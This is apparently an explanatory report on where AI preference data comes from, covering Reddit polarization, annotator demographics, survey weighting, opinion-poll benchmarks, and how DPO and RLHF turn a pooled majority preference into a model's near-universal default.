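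The researchers placed two subreddits close together if similar people comment in both, without reading the comments themselves. To find the political direction, they took the difference between r/democrats and r/Conservative and averaged it with the differences between nine similar pairs of subreddits. A subreddit's political score depends on whether its commenters have more in common with those in the left-wing or the right-wing subreddits of these pairs. As a check, the researchers compared the scores of subreddits that state a political affiliation with those affiliations, and they matched closely.

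They then measured how far from the centre the average political comment appeared each month, in standard deviations. This figure stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to the end of 2015. It rose during 2016 to a peak of 1.86 in November, the month of the presidential election, and was still above 1.44 when the data ended. The share of political comments in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016.

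The increase came entirely from the right. Between November 2015 and November 2016, the average right-wing comment moved from 2.12 to 3.55 standard deviations from the centre, while the left and centre barely moved. Large right-wing communities such as r/The_Donald were growing during this period.

People who made their first political comment on Reddit in 2016 wrote 38% of that year's political comments. If they had arrived with the average level of polarization from 2015, the overall rise in polarization would have been about 54% smaller. Some of these newcomers had used Reddit before without discussing politics, and others may have been existing users with new accounts.

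Users who were already discussing politics also shifted towards the extremes on average during 2016, whatever year they had started. But large individual shifts were rare. Before 2016, only 2–3% of users moved at least one standard deviation towards either extreme over 12 months, and even in November 2016 the figure was 11%.

These figures describe where people comment and don't measure how they vote. The method also gives each subreddit one fixed position for the whole period, so it would miss a whole community moving to the right. The findings still matter for anyone pooling Reddit votes, because a dataset drawn evenly from all political comments would contain far more material from partisan communities in late 2016 than in early 2015. Its average preferences could change a great deal even if no community's preferences changed.

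Membership can also change when a community splits. In 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets, a community for risky stock trading, left to set up r/wallstreetbetsnew because they disliked the atmosphere. Park and colleagues found that the new community became more supportive and less humorous, while the old one moved in the opposite direction. If the people who wanted a friendlier forum moved to one, both communities could have changed without anyone's tastes changing.

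With survey data, an analyst could separate changes in who makes up a population from changes in preferences within its groups. Reddit publishes vote totals but not individual votes, so even a perfect ten-year record of a subreddit's scores couldn't show whether the same people were voting differently.

Some evidence suggests that communities keep rewarding the same things. Goyal and colleagues compared popular comments from 2016 and 2022 and found that most subreddits valued similar qualities in both years. In r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum for women's perspectives, the only change to the list of valued qualities was the addition of "authenticity". The list for a forum about the game Old School RuneScape changed more, gaining "critical perspective" and losing "agreement".

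But the method could easily miss a real change or show a false one. The researchers had only 100 popular comments per subreddit per year, and they grouped GPT-4o's keywords into categories separately for each year. For example, the number of subreddits where nostalgia appeared fell from 53 to 27, which could be a real change or an effect of the grouping. The researchers say their data can't measure how much the communities changed.

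### Changes in political language

Partisan communities increasingly differ in how they use some political words. In *When Words Divide*, Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026) compared two left-leaning subreddits, r/democrats and r/liberal, with two right-leaning ones, r/conservative and r/republican. They collected nearly 4.8 million posts and comments from 2008 to 2023 and picked out 850 words clearly linked to politics.

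Their method relies on the idea that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. They divided the text into 11 periods and marked each political word according to which side had written it, so that "patriot" became "patriot_R" or "patriot_D". For each period, they trained a model called word2vec, which turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. The difference between the two sides' use of a word $w$ in period $t$ is then

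$$\text{divergence}_t(w) = 1 - \cos\big(e_t^R(w),\, e_t^D(w)\big)$$

where $e_t^R(w)$ and $e_t^D(w)$ are the lists for the right and the left. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a divergence of zero means that both sides use the word in the same contexts.

Over the whole period, "lockdown" had a divergence of 0.37. The right used it in similar contexts to "mandates", "draconian" and "restrictions", and the left used it in similar contexts to "distancing", "precautions" and "airborne". "Wars" had a divergence of only 0.14, because both sides used it mainly for foreign conflicts.

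Divergence rose significantly for 119 of the 850 words and fell significantly for 5. Another 566 had no clear trend, and the rest were too rare to test in every period. If no word's use had been changing, chance alone would have produced about 17 rises and 17 falls on average. Across 37 topics made up of related words, divergence rose significantly in eight, including guns, crime and policing, and gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and fell significantly in none.

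The two sides' language moved apart, although most individual words showed no clear trend. The right-leaning subreddits supplied about ten times as much text as the left-leaning ones, which could make the left's side of each comparison less precise. The researchers say the results hold despite this imbalance.

None of this shows that preferences between answers diverged. If conservatives start discussing lockdowns as a question of government power while liberals still discuss them as a question of public health, both might still prefer an answer that gives the dates and rules accurately. Preferences could also diverge without any change in language, if two communities stopped upvoting each other's arguments. The study also didn't follow individual users, so newcomers may have brought the new usage.

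Events can make language appear to drift. Khare and colleagues covered six events involving India and Pakistan, including the military crises of February 2019, when the Pulwama attack killed at least 40 Indian personnel, and May 2025, when India took military action against Pakistan in Operation Sindoor. For each event, the researchers measured how often comments treated the conflict as a matter of security, politics, religion, history, economics or human suffering, and how positive or negative the comments were.

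The two military crises produced almost the same mix, with a distance of 0.007 on a scale where zero means identical proportions. In August 2019, six months after Pulwama, India revoked Article 370, the part of its constitution that gave Jammu and Kashmir special status. The distance between that event and Pulwama was 0.206. The similarity between Pulwama and the 2025 crisis suggests that this difference came from the kind of event rather than a change in the communities' outlook. The data include only one constitutional crisis, though, so some of the difference may be specific to it.

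Votes can be just as sensitive to a single event. Across all six events, the general-audience communities gave negative comments about security higher scores than the India-aligned communities did, after adjustment for several other differences. The order reversed when Operation Sindoor in May 2025, which supplied 43% of the crisis-period comments, was excluded. A preference dataset collected mostly in that month could therefore misrepresent what these communities usually reward. The comparison doesn't adjust for which country a comment supported, so it may partly reflect which side each community upvoted.

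### Dates in the released data

Reddit preference datasets use time to order comments within a thread, but pool threads from different years. In the bus thread, A and B form a pair because B was posted 25 minutes after A and still scored higher. The pair would be used the same way in training whether the thread dated from 2014 or 2022.

The Stanford dataset records the time of each comment, so anyone can sort its pairs by year. Its posts all date from before 2023. However, it may cover the years unevenly, because the collection began with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and added similar ones. The dataset is also of little use for studying partisan preferences, since its 18 subreddits are mostly places to ask for advice or explanations, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice.

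ComPRed includes 63 political subreddits, but its records appear to have no dates, which would be needed to track how preferences change. Kumar and colleagues describe each record as a subreddit name, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They discuss differences between communities and treat each community's preferences as fixed.

Many Reddit datasets stop in 2023 because Reddit ended large-scale access for Pushshift, the archive most researchers relied on. ComPRed comes from a copy made in April 2023, and Yitzchak and colleagues also had to end their dataset that year. Other sources cover later years. Arctic Shift, a community-run archive, has public Reddit posts and comments from December 2005 to February 2026, and Khare and colleagues used it for their 2025 data. CommunityBench uses Reddit's official interface and covers December 2020 to September 2025.

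Researchers could look up ComPRed's comments in an archive to recover their dates, or build new comment pairs for each year. They could then, for example, train a reward model on r/Conservative's votes from 2018 and test it on pairs from each year since. No published study seems to have retrained a model on successive years of one community's votes.

A drop in accuracy on later years would show that old votes predicted new ones less well, but it could have several causes. The later threads would be about different events, and moderators might have changed the rules. Using questions that come up every year, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, would reduce the effect of different events. To find out whether individual members had changed their minds, researchers would still need to ask some of them to judge the same answers more than once.

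## Who supplies the preferences, and whom do they represent?

None of the main sources of preference data is a random sample of the public. Researchers can't tell who cast the votes on Reddit. They know more about the people who supplied the other data, some of whom worked for a contractor, while others signed up for paid research or visited a website to try out chatbots. Each route attracts a different mix of people, and statistical weighting can correct only some of the differences.

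### Small teams of contractors

Early language models learned preferences from very few people, and some of those people supplied much more data than others, so a list of contributors doesn't show whose preferences dominate. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions by browsing the web, got its data from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half of it. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) relied on about 30 regular workers. Roughly half came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and they supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. They took on more work than the others, and being paid by the task encouraged them to keep conversations short.

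Ouyang and colleagues screened the contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which answer was better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement.

Nineteen members of the team of about 40 answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and nearly 90% had a degree. These figures are uncertain because half the team didn't answer. Only three respondents were American, so the team's true American share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the others were American, to about 60%, if all of them were. OpenAI gave no such information for GPT-4 and later work, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers choose their models' values and data.

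### Websites that anyone can use

Public voting sites have far more contributors but collect less information about them. Chiang and colleagues found that 77% of conversations in Chatbot Arena's first nine months were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. Language is only a rough guide to nationality, because many people outside English-speaking countries write to chatbots in English.

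France's Compar:IA collects mostly French votes, but its voters aren't representative of the French population. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and in *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) expected one digital-skills programme to bring in over 1.5 million students during 2026. About a third of the topic labels on its prompts are for science or education. Visitors know the site may publish their prompts, so they probably don't use it for confidential work.

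Compar:IA requires no account and doesn't ask about age, occupation or location, so nobody can tell how many votes came from students, from French speakers in Belgium or Quebec, or from one person who voted hundreds of times. For the same reason, Zilinskas and colleagues had to treat every vote in the July 2026 data as independent. The site has also been adding other languages since November 2025, so a trend in its pooled votes could come from new nationalities joining.

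### Samples built to be diverse

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to represent a wider range of people, who rated their own conversations with chatbots. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research. They aimed for 300 people each from the United States and Britain, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The remaining 900 or so places were split among 33 other national studies, an average of about 27 each. Everyone spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduced a newer global dataset, PRISM's samples are too small for training a separate version of a model for each country.

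Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew groups of people at random, took each group's highest-rated AI model, and checked how well other people had rated it. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the wider population badly. In the American data, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population on average, but worse ones for people who weren't white.

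*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains preferences from paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of its 3,603 annotators, 2,215 form national subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups directly, which they can't do with Reddit's votes or most of PRISM.

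The dataset also addresses the lack of variety in the answers, which recruiting more annotators can't fix. A religious annotator who sees four secular answers has to choose a secular one. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to write most of the answers that annotators compared.

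| Source | Collected | People | Comparisons or votes | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | Published in 2022 | 115–143, depending on the count | 169,000 | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena | April 2023–January 2024 | 90,000 | 240,000 | 77% |
| PRISM | November–December 2023 | 1,500 | 27,000 | 99% |
| Compar:IA | October 2024–February 2026 | Unknown | 250,000 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Published in 2025 | 3,603 | 233,000 | 34% |

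### How a sample becomes unbalanced

One reason a sample can miss people is that they had no chance of taking part, which survey researchers call a coverage problem. Someone in India who spoke only Hindi, for example, couldn't join PRISM. English speakers in India tend to be better educated and more urban than other Indians, so an English-only sample probably makes Indian preferences look closer to American ones than they are.

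Compar:IA's voters are self-selected, meaning they choose whether to join, so Termignon and colleagues expect them to be unusually interested in AI and digital tools. The political effect of self-selection is harder to predict. If Arena's American voters are younger and more educated than average, they probably lean Democratic, but nobody can check because the vote records don't include party.

Non-response occurs when people who are invited don't take part. If conservatives who distrust technology companies ignore invitations to rate chatbots, the sample will have too few conservatives. Recruiting more conservatives until their share matches the population won't fully solve the problem, because the ones who accept will be those most comfortable with AI.

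Studies that return to the same people lose some of them, which can change the sample's political balance. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original 1,500 PRISM participants, from 52 countries, after two years. In an American study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 1,052 people completed a second round and about 400 didn't. Those who left were more often Republican, male, Hispanic and on low incomes, so comparing everyone in the first round with only the people who returned could make opinion appear to move left. The effect was small, since background predicted who would return only slightly better than chance. Age differences also vary between studies, as the people who left were somewhat older in this study but younger in the study of Mechanical Turk workers.

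Researchers can replace participants they lose. *Sample Design and Cross-sectional Weights for the Brazilian PCSVDF-Mulher Study* (2023) describes a survey of women that lost 55% of its members between 2016 and 2017. The researchers recruited substitutes from the same households or others nearby. This restores the sample's size and location but doesn't provide the missing women's later answers.

### Weighting and what it costs

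When a sample has too many people from one group, researchers can count each of their answers less. The usual weight for group $g$ is

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

Suppose 1,000 people each choose between a short answer and a long one. Group A supplies 800 of these people and group B supplies 200, but the two groups are equally large in the population. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the short answer, the raw result is 62% for the short answer. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B. With these weights, each group counts as 500 people and the result becomes 50%, the correct figure for two equally large groups.

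The price is precision, because half the result now depends on only 200 people. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on answer $i$. The weighted result is about as precise as one from 640 people recruited in the right proportions. If answers in both groups were evenly split, the margin of error would grow from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. With only 10 answers from group B, each would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

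A developer can use the same weights in training by multiplying each record's loss by its weight. A careless annotator in group B then distorts training four times as much as one in group A. If the two groups have the same preferences, the weighting has no benefit to offset this distortion.

The formula also applies when a few people supply most of the data. If each person's answers reflect one set of tastes, $w_i$ becomes the number of answers that person gave. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied half the data, so the 56 then amount to at most 18 equal contributors.

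### When weighting fails

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the data. None of the InstructGPT contractors who reported their age was 65 or older. If the same was true of the other contractors, the data can't show what people that age prefer. Weighting is also impossible if nobody recorded which groups people belong to, as on Compar:IA.

A less obvious problem arises when the people who take part differ from the rest of their group. Suppose only the most technically minded members of group B join the sample, and 60% of them prefer the short answer, compared with 30% of the whole group. The raw result is 68%, and weighting lowers it to 65%, but the true figure is still 50%. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would reduce the random error but leave the weighted estimate near 65%.

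Narrower groups can help, but each has fewer people. Dividing PRISM's 300 Americans by two genders, five age bands and five ethnic groups would leave an average of six people in each combination. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that such fine divisions can create apparent differences from very little evidence.

They also show that a model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose answer A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50%.

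### Why a balanced sample ages

A sample that matches the population when researchers collect it may not match for long. In late 2023, about 7% of PRISM's participants reported using language models every day. Kirk and colleagues describe the next two years as a period of rapid adoption. Rebalancing the sample by age or ethnicity wouldn't correct for this, because people in every age and ethnic group started using chatbots more.

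Suppose half of the population now uses chatbots daily. Weighting PRISM to match would give each daily user a weight of about 7 and reduce the effective sample from 1,500 to about 390. The weighted sample could still be unrepresentative, because the roughly 105 participants who used chatbots daily in 2023 were early adopters, and their tastes may differ from those of today's daily users. The ratings are also dated, since participants judged replies from 2023 models that were instructed to stay within 50 words.

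Political balance can go out of date in the same way. A sample with the right number of Republicans and Democrats becomes unbalanced if some people switch parties, even if everyone in the sample still prefers the same kinds of answers.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

To learn whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers often use polls, which usually sample people more carefully than preference datasets do. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls. Pew recruits people by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, reaches households without internet access by phone or by giving them tablets, and supplies weights to correct for non-response. OpinionQA breaks the answers down by 60 American groups, including party, religion, age and income groups.

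To compare a model with one of these groups, the researchers show it a question with lettered options. They read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter, set aside any option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. The score is then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_m(q), D_g(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m(q)$ and $D_g(q)$ are the model's and the group's answers to question $q$, and $N_q$ is the number of options. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far answers have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

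Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

GlobalOpinionQA makes similar comparisons between countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Their score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and a country's. That distance ignores the order of the options, so both models in the example above would score 0. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable. National averages also hide disagreement within countries, as Durmus and colleagues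 acknowledge, so a model could match Brazil's average without resembling either the country's left or its right.

Each poll records opinions at the time it was taken. OpinionQA's polls date from April 2017 to July 2021. In May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release, respondents said how they felt about computer programs making hiring decisions. Work on the World Values Survey's seventh wave also began in 2017. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) lists 57 countries surveyed by 2020, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) counts 66 countries and regions in the latest data.

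If a new model scores lower on OpinionQA than an old one, its answers may be less like the American public's, or public opinion may have changed and the model's answers may reflect that change. New polls with the same questions could show which. The World Values Survey repeats most of its questions, but a new wave appears only every 5 to 10 years, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026).

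Poll answers, like votes on Reddit, show which views people support, which may differ from the answers they want from a chatbot. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a way to examine models, not a target to optimize, and note that matching a group's views isn't always desirable.

A survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to measuring preferences between answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in Community Alignment's five countries, matching each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and picked one of four chatbot answers to each. Repeating this survey with the same answers would directly test whether national preferences change.

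### Which public should the sample represent?

Weighting requires a target population, and choosing one is partly a moral and political decision. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on or closely related to representing diverse preferences in AI. Only 29 specified both how a model should handle disagreement and which real group of people should be the standard.

A company might choose to represent its users' preferences, because users read the answers and can complain about them. This makes sense for matters such as length and tone. But users are people who like the product enough to use it, so a company whose chatbot puts off conservatives or older people would receive little feedback from them. The mix of users also changes as the product spreads, and heavy users count more than occasional ones unless the company gives each person equal weight.

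Citizens are a more natural target for a government service, since everyone pays for it and may have to rely on it. But many citizens will have no settled preference about chatbots. A global product also has no single citizenry, so its developer has to choose how to weight different countries, and more data cannot settle that choice. In Community Alignment's five countries, India would have about two-thirds of the total weight if every person counted equally, and one-fifth if every country did.

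Some of the people a model affects may never use it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers wrote that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a system that helps doctors take clinical notes. The doctor might prefer terse notes full of abbreviations, while the patient might want notes they can read. Families, insurers and hospital managers also have a stake. Ziems and colleagues suggest considering who is most likely to be harmed and who has least say in the design, but they offer no formula for choosing among these groups. In this case that could well be the patients, whose preferences would be missing from a log of the doctors' ratings.

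## How does one group's preference become a model's default?

A developer can favour one public without ever deciding which one a model should represent. Standard training pools the labels from all annotators, and tuning can then turn a modest majority preference into the answer that nearly every user gets. But experiments that change whose labels a model learns from have so far found small effects, and many of a model's leanings are present before it is trained on any preference data.

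### From 62% support to a 99% default

Suppose annotators compare two answers about whether a city should make its buses free. Answer A argues for free buses and answer B argues against them. Bus riders supply 70% of the labels and pick A 80% of the time. Drivers supply the other 30% and pick A 20% of the time. The proportions match those in the earlier example of programmers and other visitors, so pooled support for A is again 62%.

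In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that predicts this figure is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. So far, the reward model represents the pooled labels accurately.

The tuning step then exaggerates them. By the formula that DPO starts from, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Writing $p$ for pooled support and dividing A's probability by B's gives

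$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the model gave answers A and B equally often before tuning, the first fraction is 1. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the annotators' odds of 1.63 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 134 to 1, so the tuned model gives answer A 99.3% of the time.

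This happens because training aims to maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and doesn't reward matching the split among annotators. Switching from an even split to A every time raises the average score by about 0.245, since half the answers gain 0.49. The penalty for the switch is only 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proved the result for both RLHF and DPO. According to the paper, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. At 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

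The default can also flip when the mix of annotators changes, even if neither riders nor drivers change their minds. The model would give A 92% of the time if riders supplied 60% of the labels, but only 8% of the time if they supplied 40%.

Exaggerating the majority's preference is sometimes right. If everyone preferred A and the votes for B were mistakes, a model that always gave A would suit everyone. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in Anthropic's early preference data, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But tuning has the same effect whether the 38% who chose B made a mistake or hold a different view.

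The starting model matters too. The table shows how often the tuned model would give A when pooled support is 62%.

| Share of A before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 15% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 57% | Over 99.9% |

The stronger the penalty, the more the trained model keeps the starting model's preferences instead of adopting the majority's. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in the bottom left of the table, where a starting model that almost always gives one answer keeps giving it regardless of what annotators prefer. Its experiments found this in two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

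All these percentages assume that tuning runs until nothing more can improve. Developers stop earlier, so real models should be less extreme.

### How the most popular answer can lose

Pooling preferences amounts to an exaggerated majority vote when there are only two answers, but with more, the answer that most people like best can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when a dataset mixes groups without recording who chose what, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a measure from an old voting rule. It is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all the answers it could face. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

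Suppose 60% of annotators like free buses best, then cheaper fares, then no change. The other 40% like cheaper fares best, then no change, then free buses. Free buses win 60% of choices against each alternative, so their average is 60%. Cheaper fares win 40% against free buses and 100% against no change, so their average is 70%. Cheaper fares therefore get the highest score, even though most annotators prefer free buses.

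That result, which many people would call a sensible compromise, depends on "no change" being among the answers. Without it, free buses win 60–40. A developer can therefore change the default by changing which answers annotators see, even if the annotators and their preferences stay the same.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer no change over cheaper fares, the average for cheaper fares would drop to 40%, and free buses would rank first with 60%.

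Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Those users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so training on the pooled labels makes the chatbot mention it less. The low-income minority may need the grant to afford college. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. They also warn that giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

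Researchers tested pooling on Anthropic's early data, where some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. One trained on both did so 25% of the time, so its preferences were a mixture that matched neither set of labeling instructions.

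### Training on one group's ratings

Training the same model on different groups' labels is the most direct way to find out how much the choice of annotators matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers on five qualities. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

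The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open-weight models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings for the groups they were comparing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results.

| Ratings used for training | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher |
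| White rather than Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher |
| Female rather than male | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower |

These are points out of 100, and the paper's results section gives slightly different figures (4.9, 4.6 and 3.5). The effects were small but statistically significant, and they were limited to certain measures. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

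Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity. None of these scores measures a political opinion, and the gaps may come from rating habits as well as values. Someone who generously rates most answers as emotionally aware provides less information for training a model to recognize which ones are. Training on generous ratings could therefore produce a less aware model even if everyone agreed on what awareness was. Comparing each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings would help separate habits from values.

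The choice of judge also matters. Ali and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. But if GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness more as liberal raters do, a model trained on liberals' ratings will score higher for that reason alone. A panel of conservatives might have preferred the other model.

How the researchers combined the ratings had more effect than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with the untuned models, while taking a majority vote on each answer lowered it by 16. Using only the answers all raters agreed on lowered it by 4. Averaging the ratings into one label per answer lowered toxicity by 23 points, even though it leaves less training data than keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

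Researchers at Stanford University ran a small experiment to test whether a model can pick up national opinions from preference labels on neutral conversations. They took about 600 preference pairs per country from American, British, Chilean and Mexican participants in PRISM, leaving out conversations about values or controversial subjects. They used DPO to train a separate copy of a model for each country, then compared the copies' answers with national polls in GlobalOpinionQA.

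The American and British copies differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks, but only 3 of 22 measured features differed reliably. A classifier distinguished their writing with 53% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The copies didn't reliably take on their own country's opinions. All four matched American and British polls better than Chilean and Mexican ones. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries' polls slightly worse than the other countries' polls on average, though these differences could be due to chance.

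This is weak evidence against such transfer, because the model had only 0.5 billion parameters, far fewer than most chatbots, and was trained on only 600 pairs. A larger model trained on more data might pick up opinions that this one missed. Still, the result fits the narrow effects in the study by Ali and colleagues, where training changed the quality people had rated but not the other one.

### When both answers take the same side

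Preference labels can teach a model which side to take only if the two answers take different sides. In popular training datasets, the answers often don't, according to *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

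The largest changes came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers fine-tuned some models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and others on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset was made to teach a view on immigration, but both changed how the smaller Llama model answered questions about it. Training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 38 points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

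Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets and concluded that this caused "minimal to no value drift", but some of the shifts they measured were larger than that suggests. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the original RLHF method, raised support for action on climate change by 20 points. SimPO, a method related to DPO, raised it by 27, while DPO raised it by 1. DPO also made neutral answers 10 to 13 points less common on the three topics the paper reports in detail. These shifts are mostly smaller than the largest ones from supervised fine-tuning, but users would notice them.

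To test what preference training can do when answers disagree, the researchers had a model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as chosen in one version of the data and the opposed answers as chosen in the other.

When the supportive answers were labelled as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO didn't raise it at all. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but opposition didn't become its usual stance. So DPO could more easily strengthen a stance the model already took fairly often than establish a rare one. The pooling formula gives the same pattern, raising a starting share of 50% to 99.3% and a starting share of 1% to 57%.

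The PPO result is harder to reconcile with the formula. One side won every comparison in this data, so a fully tuned model should have taken that side almost every time. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty did produce larger shifts. The reward model may also have learned only a weak preference for the winning side, or training may have stopped long before the model reached its optimum. The same labels can therefore produce a strong default or none, depending on the algorithm.

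### Leanings in the training text

Developers train models on a great deal of political writing before training them on any preference data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the datasets behind three open models and used AI models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. They also compared the documents' positions with those of the three open models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection.

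| Model and training stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.66 (not significant) |

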